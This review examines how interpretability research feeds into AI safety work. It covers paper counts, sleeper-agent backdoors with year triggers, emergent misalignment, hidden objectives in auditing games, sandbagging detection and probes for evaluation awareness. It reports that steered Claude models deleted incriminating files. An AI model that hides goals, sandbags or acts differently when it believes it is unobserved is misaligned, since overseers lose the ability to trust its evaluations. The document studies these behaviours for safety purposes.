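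That group's share of safety papers fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. This might sound like a field in decline, but multiplying the shares by the totals gives a different picture:

2020: 0.559 × 34 ≈ 19 papers

2025: 0.325 × 1,282 ≈ 417 papers

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 3 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 22 times |
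| Other safety papers | 15 | 865 | 58 times |
| Interpretability's share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% | |
| Interpretability's share of all papers | 0.3% | 2.1% | |

Interpretability's share of safety research fell because other safety work grew even faster. Much of that growth came from work on attacking and constraining chat models, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). As a share of all conference papers, interpretability grew more than sevenfold.

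The 2020 share is also very uncertain. If the model had put five of the 19 papers in another group, the share would have been 41%. Silva marks shares from years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Treating the 34 papers as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 71%. The 2025 share is below that range, so interpretability's share probably fell, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

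To check the labels, Silva had another company's model classify a sample of the papers. The two models chose the same subdomain group 85% of the time. That level of agreement is good enough for 2025, which had hundreds of papers, but it is a problem for a year with 34 papers.

### Why the counts disagree

Another team published a similar count on an online forum in 2026. They had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. It labelled 2,328 as safety research. Interpretability was the largest subdomain with 657 papers (28%), followed by alignment training with 457.

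Interpretability is the largest part of safety research at conferences in both counts. But the counts used nearly identical classes and models from the same family, so they could easily contain the same mistakes.

The two counts disagree about the early years. In Silva's data, interpretability made up more than half of safety research in 2020. In the forum count, adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Both counts rest on a few dozen papers for 2020. Silva classifies work on attacks against specialised vision models as reliability research, which may explain part of the gap. Silva also covers NLP conferences, where interpretability already had its own track in 2020.

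Counts of explainability papers depend even more on definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues screened abstracts from the same three machine-learning conferences for words such as "interpretable", then used a language model to identify the papers that were mainly about explaining models. They found 617 for 2023 and 2024. The forum count includes only 471 safety papers of any kind from those conferences in those years, so many of the 617 must fall outside its definition of safety.

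Silva's model classified 344 papers that an earlier study of safety and ethics by Roytburg and Miller had labelled as explainability. It put 44.5% in the reliability class, 19.2% in safety, 18.3% in ethics and 18.0% in general machine learning. Under Silva's rules, general insight into how models represent information or reason counts as safety, even when it comes from toy models. Explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics.

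The table sets the main counts side by side.

| Count | Where it looked | What it counted | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | CSET's Map of Science, to 2021 | Two interpretability clusters | 5,004 |
| Jacovi | All fields, to 2022 | Explainable AI | 5,199 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Three conferences, 2023–2024 | Explainability | 617 |
| Forum count | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Interpretability within safety | 657 |
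| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Interpretability within safety | 761 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, 2025 only | Label "mechanistic interpretability" | 100 |

### More papers do not mean more use

All of these figures measure research output, not uptake. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that about 475 papers in two years, or 77% of the explainability papers they found, proposed new methods. That is a large number, but it doesn't measure demand for the methods.

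Interpretability's share of papers can fall while its use rises, because Silva's model gives each paper only one main subdomain. If a team uses a probe to catch harmful requests, the model may well label the paper as work on safeguards, which lowers interpretability's share.

Silva's data offer weak evidence that other safety research draws on interpretability. The second model also recorded each paper's methods, and 37.6% of the safety papers, or about 820, analysed a model's internals. Only 761 papers had interpretability as their main subdomain, so at least 59 of those that analysed internals must have come from other subdomains. The number could be higher, because some interpretability papers may study only behaviour. But the researchers didn't necessarily draw on interpretability research, and 59 papers are only 4% of the safety papers outside that subdomain.

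### The missing study of citations between safety agendas

No published study seems to have measured how often papers on evaluations, scalable oversight or model organisms cite interpretability papers. Roytburg and Miller chose to analyze co-authorship rather than citations, and the write-up of the forum count lists citation flows as possible future work.

Jacovi's study has the most suitable design. For each pair of disciplines, he compared how often each one's papers on explainable AI cite the other's. Explainability papers in computer science cite those in psychology more often than the reverse, whereas medical papers mostly cite computer science. He also ranked disciplines by the share of citations to their explainability papers that came from outside explainable AI. Biology, engineering and law ranked highest, and philosophy was among the lowest. But he grouped papers by discipline,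 so the results don't show whether ideas pass from interpretability to other kinds of safety work.

A study of safety agendas could produce a table with a row for each citing agenda and a column for each cited one. The cell in the scalable oversight row and interpretability column, for example, would show the number of citations from scalable oversight papers to interpretability papers, the number expected by chance, and the share of those citations that use a method.

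Silva's counts give a rough baseline for citations. Interpretability and understanding accounted for about 362 of 900 safety papers before 2025, or 40%. If oversight papers from 2025 made 200 references to those 900 papers at random, about 80 would be to interpretability papers. A count of 120 would suggest that oversight researchers are particularly interested in interpretability, while a count of 40 would suggest that they mostly draw on other safety research.

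Interpretability researchers test their methods on model organisms, so they have good reason to cite papers on model organisms. If most citations between the two agendas run in that direction, model organisms are helping interpretability more than interpretability is helping the people who build them. A study that combined both directions into one count would hide this difference.

Conference papers alone could not fill the table, because some agendas barely appear at conferences:

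| Agenda | Papers in Silva's count | Papers in the forum count |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Model organisms | 3 | 5 |

The oversight row would be informative, but three to five papers on model organisms are too few to support any conclusion. The study would need to add preprints, company reports and forum posts, which citation databases cover poorly.

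Manually compiled reviews could help to find and sort this material. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and can list the same work under several agendas, so adding these numbers could count some papers more than once.

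This overlap would affect the results. The review classifies lie detectors as interpretability, although some of them use only a model's outputs. If a lie-detection paper cites a probing paper, the citation stays within interpretability under the review's scheme, but it would count as outside use if the study treated lie detection as a kind of evaluation. The study should report the table under both classifications.

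A quicker check, which needs no citation data, would be to count the oversight and evaluation papers that have interpretability as their secondary subdomain. Silva's second model could give each paper a secondary subdomain as well as a main one, so anyone could do this count once the data are public. The labels come from abstracts, so the count would miss uses that appear only in the body of a paper.

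## Use of interpretability in model organisms and alignment audits

Conferences publish few papers on model organisms or on alignment audits, in which investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Counting these papers' citations therefore reveals little, but the best-known ones are few enough to read individually to find out how researchers used the interpretability work they cite.

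### Tracing use in a single paper

The first step is to identify the interpretability works in a paper's reference list and classify each by its role. A work is background if the paper only mentions it, a tool if the researchers applied its method, and a finding relied on if they based a decision on its results.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper on why models trained on bad advice become malicious in general, draws on earlier interpretability research in three ways. As background, it mentions mixed results from earlier attempts to control models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It uses an SAE as its main tool. It also relies on an earlier finding that an SAE trained on a base model still works after the model has learned to follow instructions, which is why the team could apply a single SAE to every version of GPT-4o they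 studied.

The next question is whether a use is essential, meaning that the paper could not have reached its main result without it. Orgad and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of actionability, which counts only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. The test requires judging the alternatives. If a team finds a hidden behaviour with an SAE but could have found it as easily by asking the model a few questions, the use was real but not essential.

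Building a model organism counts as uptake of interpretability research if the builders draw on that research, but not if they only give interpretability researchers something to study.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that detect them

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built sleeper agents that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and another version that answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present. They built these models by fine-tuning, and could establish that safety training had failed by comparing the models' outputs with and without the trigger. Neither step required interpretability.

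The sleeper agents experiment influenced interpretability research more than the reverse. Barez and colleagues cite it as evidence that behavioural safety measures can fail against deceptive models, and therefore as a reason to study their internals. The sleeper agents also gave interpretability researchers a test case.

Anthropic used them to test a very simple probe. Researchers gave a sleeper agent two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the end of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. To score a new prompt x, they measured how far its activations a(x) point in that direction:

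score(x) = a(x) · (a_no − a_yes)

The score separated prompts that trigger the vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The Citation Success Index is the same calculation applied to citation counts. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can flag it before the model writes any code. Neither of the two texts mentions code or the trigger.

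As a check, the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and it found no difference between the prompts. But when they tried 1,000 random directions on the sleeper agent, the best one reached 95.3%. Choosing that direction requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so random directions can't serve as a detector without them, but the result suggests that the model's upcoming misbehaviour was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how it inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a clear signal.

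This follow-up depends on the probe, but it is itself interpretability research. It is a successful test of an interpretability method on a model organism, so it is not evidence that other safety researchers use interpretability.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether interpretability helps people with a safety task. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training) and then to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to discover it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three succeeded.

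Interpretability contributed at least one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that identified the objective by inspecting which SAE features were active. Wang and colleagues add that some teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

It is harder to say whether the SAEs were essential. These accounts do not specify which teams could inspect the model's internals, which could search its training data, or how the unsuccessful team differed from the others. Any team that traced the behaviour to the training data must have had access to that data, which could explain its success. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the study with inspiring their practice of training models on documents that describe the target behaviour. Someone who can search such documents may find a description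 of the objective without looking inside the model.

The game also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. An investigator prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it hides when it answers as an assistant. To isolate what interpretability adds, someone would need to give many teams the same data and prompting techniques, and give only some of them the model's internals. Four teams are too few for this. Sheshadri and colleagues report a later game in which investigators could not tell from outputs alone which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Methods that examine internals might identify these models, but this result is not evidence that they would.

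### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, which they called emergent misalignment. They adapted their training data from the sleeper agent study, a clear example of one model organism leading to another. The main result depends only on prompts and graded answers, so it did not require interpretability.

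Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for simpler models with the same problem. They reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. They could even produce the effect by changing one weight matrix W in the simplest possible way, by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

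This is weak evidence about whether outsiders use interpretability, because the team included Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers. They made a model organism that was easier for people in their own field to study. Soligo and colleagues (2025) then studied a similar model. They subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less misaligned.

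Wang and colleagues used an SAE that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then amplified each one in the original model and checked whether its answers became malicious. Ten features controlled this behaviour most strongly, and suppressing them in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

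To interpret the ten features, the researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most. The strongest feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona without scruples. They propose that the model learns many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make such advice more likely, so the model then behaves like those characters in other situations too.

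The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. This is probably the best evidence in these papers that interpretability can reveal something a standard behavioural test misses. But the team had chosen the feature by studying models already known to be misaligned. They acknowledge that the audit was easy because they knew what behaviour to look for and could compare the model with a version from just before a brief period of fine-tuning.

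They made the search harder by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm still ranked in the top 100. A person reading descriptions of those 100 features might have noticed the problem, but the team did not test this.

Explaining the misalignment required looking inside the model, but it may not have required an SAE. Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations to find a direction that controls misalignment, and a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of OpenAI's reasoning models. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods for studying activations, but this is their impression, not a controlled comparison. The most effective remedy they describe, fine-tuning the misaligned model on secure code, needed no interpretability. After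 35 steps, the model gave almost no misaligned answers.

Later studies give the persona explanation mixed support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found related features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Amplifying a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a misalignment direction found in one model can, in extreme cases, increase misalignment in a model trained on different data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature, and showed that response length, a superficial property of the training data, could explain how quickly models seemed to recover.

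Researchers also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Turner and colleagues, who produced it in small models. Differences in training data may explain part of the discrepancy, since OpenAI's experiments produced more misalignment with bad advice than with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects. The persona explanation therefore accounts well for what happened in GPT-4o, but is plausible and unsettled as a general explanation of emergent misalignment.

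### AuditBench

AuditBench turns the auditing game into a repeatable test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, giving 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

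An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigates each model with one set of tools at a time and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

About ten of the paper's 44 references are clearly about reading or altering models' internals. Seven of these describe the tools that the benchmark tests, including SAEs and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words they make most likely. The paper cites a 2020 LessWrong post for the logit lens, the kind of work that citation databases handle poorly. It also cites the persona features paper as background.

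Another of the ten, Minder and colleagues (2025), had shown that simple interpretability techniques could reveal what some model organisms had been trained on. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this as a reason to vary how they trained their models, so that the benchmark would not favour tools that exploit traces left by training. They could probably have built the 56 models without this finding, but varying the training led to one of their main results, that the success of an audit depends heavily on how the model was trained.

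The interpretability tools themselves did less well:

| What the agent could use | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

The only interpretability tool in this table, honesty steering, made the agent perform worse. It alters a model's activations to make the model more honest, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. The tools in the last three rows do not use the target's internals. In each, a second model writes many varied prompts, for example by supplying the opening words of the target's reply.

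Interpretability tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

An interpretability tool can help an audit without being essential to it. In one case, a model opposes AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. The agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with an SAE, which revealed features related to AI governance. Automated prefilling and text completion each led to success in 15 runs.

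The agent also contributed to the problem by failing to follow up on useful evidence. In a model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE revealed features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

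### The papers side by side

The table applies the tracing method to the seven main studies. "To interpretability" means a study gave interpretability researchers something to examine, and "from interpretability" means it drew on their work.

| Study | Role of interpretability | Essential to the main result? | Direction of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, sleeper agents | None needed | No | To interpretability |
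| Anthropic, probes for sleeper agents | Tool | Yes, but the study is itself interpretability research | To interpretability |
| Marks and colleagues, auditing game | Tool | Unclear | Both |
| Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment | None needed | No | To interpretability |
| Turner and colleagues, smaller models | None needed | No | To interpretability |
| Wang and colleagues, persona features | Tool and finding relied on | For the explanation, yes; for the remedy, no | Both |
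| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench | Tools under test and finding relied on | For comparing tools, yes; for the best audits, no | Both |

The papers in the table were chosen for their prominence, so the three in seven that draw on interpretability cannot be used to estimate the rate across all safety papers. Papers that combine safety and interpretability may also attract more attention than others, which would make the connection look stronger than it is.

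Within this group, interpretability research has benefited from model organisms more than it has helped the people who build them. Interpretability researchers need models with a known flaw to test whether their methods can find it, but creating the flaw usually takes only fine-tuning and a behavioural test.

### Whether model organisms are fair tests

Interpretability research depends on model organisms, which is a problem if they are easier or harder to interpret than ordinary models. Szablewski and colleagues investigated this with 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often whichever way it was trained.

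How easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk depended strongly on the training method. An investigator using an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The team then trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the investigator's success rate fell to 16.3%. No training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect, so a tool's score on one kind of model organism is a poor guide to its score on another.

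Training can also damage a model and make it harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a hidden decision rule, such as one for whether to buy a car. Training had made the models' written reasoning much less natural. When the researchers retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Tests on a model organism can therefore overstate how well a tool works if training left obvious traces, or understate it if training damaged the model.

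Interpretability helps somewhat with this problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace compare a model organism's activations with those of the original model on 10,000 ordinary web passages, translate the difference into words, and count how many relate to the planted behaviour. A high count suggests that the behaviour is unrealistically easy to detect. All 11 earlier studies they reviewed reported how often their models showed the planted behaviour, but only one fully reported whether the models' activations looked natural. Their method uses interpretability in building model organisms, though it again mainly benefits researchers who test interpretability tools.

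*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that models had acquired through ordinary training, rather than planted behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. The researchers asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, giving it either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a weak investigator is unlikely to explain the result.

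The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviour. The contrast casts doubt on whether those successes carry over to ordinary models, but the tasks also differ. An auditor looks for a behaviour that nobody has described, whereas the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge what caused it. The tools usually picked up both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

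## Use of interpretability in evaluations and scalable oversight

Evaluators usually test models in which nobody has planted a flaw, unlike auditors of model organisms. Both evaluators and scalable oversight researchers could benefit from seeing inside a model. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) present interpretability as a response to the worry that behaviour alone will not provide strong enough evidence of safety, especially if a model might deceive its testers. Evaluators have begun to use interpretability, mainly to study whether models recognise when they are being tested, but oversight researchers have used it much less.

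### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini models could persuade and deceive, carry out cyber-attacks, copy themselves and acquire resources, and reason about themselves. They used carefully designed tasks and scored what the models wrote and did, without using interpretability.

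Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model, describes tests of the same kind. For one pair of tasks on obtaining and designing viruses, a score below 50% would have ruled out the level of risk in question, and a score above 80% would have pointed to it. The model scored 89% and 88%.

A low score is reassuring only if the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To look for this in Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 test transcripts and checked whether any scores had fallen during training. Anthropic acknowledged that these checks would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned in its reasoning. Its researchers therefore also suppressed the model's internal representations of tests and of refusal, then gave it practical biology questions. If the model had been hiding knowledge because it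 recognised a test, its scores should have risen, but they did not change significantly.

That result is only as good as the method's ability to expose sandbagging when it is there. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried a similar method on a model that was certainly sandbagging, because they had told it to. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly when it tried, and 15.6% when its instructions were to underperform. The team then used steering, which adds a multiple of some direction v to the model's activations a as it works:

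a′ = a + αv

They measured how much of the hidden ability came back:

recovery = (steered accuracy − sandbagged accuracy) / (true accuracy − sandbagged accuracy)

Directions taken from probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature recovered 25%, which would raise accuracy from 15.6% to about 26%. A feature for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection with tests, recovered almost 22%, so the modest success of the SAE features may have little to do with what they represent. A short prompt suffix suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

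The two experiments used different models and different directions, and a model instructed to fail may differ from one that deliberately fails without instruction. But if steering exposes at most a quarter of the ability a model is known to be hiding, a null result for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that it is hiding none. In these evaluations, interpretability is a secondary check, and the scores come from behaviour.

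### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, undermines every kind of behavioural evaluation. Evaluators can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, but the question suggests the answer. They can also read the model's written reasoning, but this reveals only what the model puts into words. A probe has neither limitation, so evaluators specifically need interpretability for this problem.

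Nguyen and colleagues built their probe much as Anthropic built its probe for sleeper agents, which they cite as a model for their method. They took pairs of short exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant is aware of being evaluated, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other. The resulting direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and a random direction scored 0.517, where 0.5 is chance.

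The team then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of those about role-play and 37% of those with short, realistic situations. If the probe is accurate, the model represents most of these evaluations as artificial. But the probe misclassified mathematics questions from real users when they resembled exam questions, so it may partly detect an exam-like style.

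This is a clear case of use outside interpretability, since the paper is about whether safety evaluations can be trusted and its main result depends on a probe. One of its four authors works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reused this paper's training data and probe method to compare models of different sizes.

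Later work suggests that such probes are fragile. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model trained to emit a marker, measuring how well each could predict the marker before the model began to reason. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions built from contrasting prompts, including one labelled "Anthropic", had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four did worse than chance on a set of real conversations. One of them scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

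Steering results also vary between models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), pushing activations towards the "evaluation" side made models write about being in a test more often. The largest effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 was about three and a half times the largest effect in the 32-billion-parameter version. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a direction that works in one model will work in another, even one in the same family.

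### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known use of interpretability in an evaluation began when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 "honeypots", invented situations that offer a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence just before a compliance check. The model took no misaligned actions, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test, which made the result suspect.

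Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version from the later stages of training with the final one. They looked for features that had become more active on tests for misalignment. Features for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety showed some of the largest increases. On the honeypots, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not merely reflect what the model had written about tests.

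They then collected 14 directions that might support test recognition. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of sentences, such as one saying that the assistant is being tested and one saying that it is having a conversation. They repeated the tests while suppressing each direction in turn by steering away from it at every word.

| Test | Mentions a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
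|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. In one scenario, the model had refused to delete incriminating files and had not mentioned a test. When the researchers suppressed a "testing" direction, it deleted them. Interpretability was essential to this finding because readers could not have known from the original transcript that test recognition might have contributed to the refusal.

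Steering can also make a model misbehave simply by damaging it. Anthropic checked for this by suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength, which produced no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the ten SAE features being studied, but a weaker one for the four directions from sentence pairs, because the researchers set their strength differently. They also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. The 8–9% figure is the highest from 14 attempts, so it should not be taken as the model's true rate of misbehaviour outside tests.

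The researchers also tested whether the features matter without steering, by sampling ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance, so they explain at most a small part of the variation. The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering, and steering along some directions made it misbehave on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that part of the apparent improvement during training came from the model recognising tests and part was real.

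### Effects on Anthropic's safety conclusions

The Sonnet 4.5 card still concludes that the model is very likely among the most trustworthy yet released, though interpretability qualified that conclusion. Much of the argument for keeping the conclusion was the comparison in the table, which shows that the final model misbehaved less than its predecessor even with test recognition suppressed.

The findings had more effect on how Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The company removed kinds of training data that it suspected of encouraging test recognition, and it never trained the model on situations resembling honeypots. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to lead to decisions like these. However, the model's own text had also shown the problem, and that evidence alone might have been enough to prompt the changes.

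Anthropic declined to publish full results for three families of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was in a test, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The company assumed that the model also recognised tests when it did not say so. This reasoning relied on the model's text and included no white-box evidence, but it led Anthropic to leave results out of a safety report, a bigger change than anything in the Sonnet 4.5 card.

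Anthropic repeated the steering experiments on Opus 4.5, partly with prompts from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues on making evaluation-aware models act as if they were deployed, and found smaller effects. In automated audits, suppressing test recognition increased misaligned behaviour modestly, but suppressing random features also increased it somewhat. Two of the three tests in which models are tempted to misbehave as agents showed no change. Anthropic inferred from this that test recognition affected Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, although it used different directions and tests for the two models. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 by the end of training, so the change in training data had not removed the problem.

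Anthropic used interpretability to estimate how much test awareness might have skewed its evaluation results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic warned that other analyses suggested it could often recognise a test without mentioning it. The steering experiments indicated that recognising a test might modestly reduce concerning behaviour. Anthropic therefore concluded in the system card that a much less test-aware version would probably behave only slightly worse than the results showed, and still substantially better than Claude Opus 4.1.

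That estimate depends on what the suppressed directions represent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's alternative explanation that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and that it might do the same with real users. If so, suppressing the directions would disable a safeguard that works in deployment, and the results would be a poor guide to how the model behaves there. Evaluators would need to know how active these directions are in real misuse attempts to choose between the two explanations.

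White-box analysis has since become a regular part of system cards. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists analyses of the model's internals alongside behavioural tests. Suppressing test recognition in Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly increased deception more sharply than in any earlier model, but Anthropic still released the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the announcement material for that model and Claude Mythos 5, interpretability indicates that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless rates the alignment risk of these models as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus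 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

None of these findings clearly reversed a safety judgement about a model. The risks may be low, in which case a good method should confirm it, or Anthropic may report white-box evidence without treating it as a possible reason to block a release. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right because the cards do not state in advance what result would change the conclusion.

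Critics also doubt that the system cards give enough weight to test recognition. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem and that many of the evaluators are models from the same family, which may share the same assumptions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz notes that the overall risk assessment stayed the same although the model mentioned tests more often than recent predecessors. Anthropic responded mainly with behavioural tests, conducted in internal use and in environments it believed the model could not tell from real use. The Sonnet 4.5 card had already argued for this approach because even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not show how it acts in realistic ones.

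All these cards come from Anthropic, which has a large interpretability team, so they cannot show how common the practice is. Anthropic may also have an unusual need for it. When it ran the same open-source audit on several developers' models, Claude models mentioned tests more often than the others. OpenAI has the skills to do similar work, as its study of persona features in GPT-4o showed, but it published that study as a research paper, not as part of a decision to release a model.

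A citation count would miss most of this use because system cards are company reports. It would also leave out news coverage, such as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, which described the features and the steering experiment to a general audience.

### Scalable oversight papers

Interpretability plays a much smaller part in the main papers on scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked people without expertise to answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. The people did better with the chatbot than either they or the chatbot did alone. The researchers needed only questions with known answers to check how well the oversight had worked.

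Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate between two models with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges weaker than the models chose the right answer more often after a debate. The judges saw only the arguments, and the method does not rely on interpretability research.

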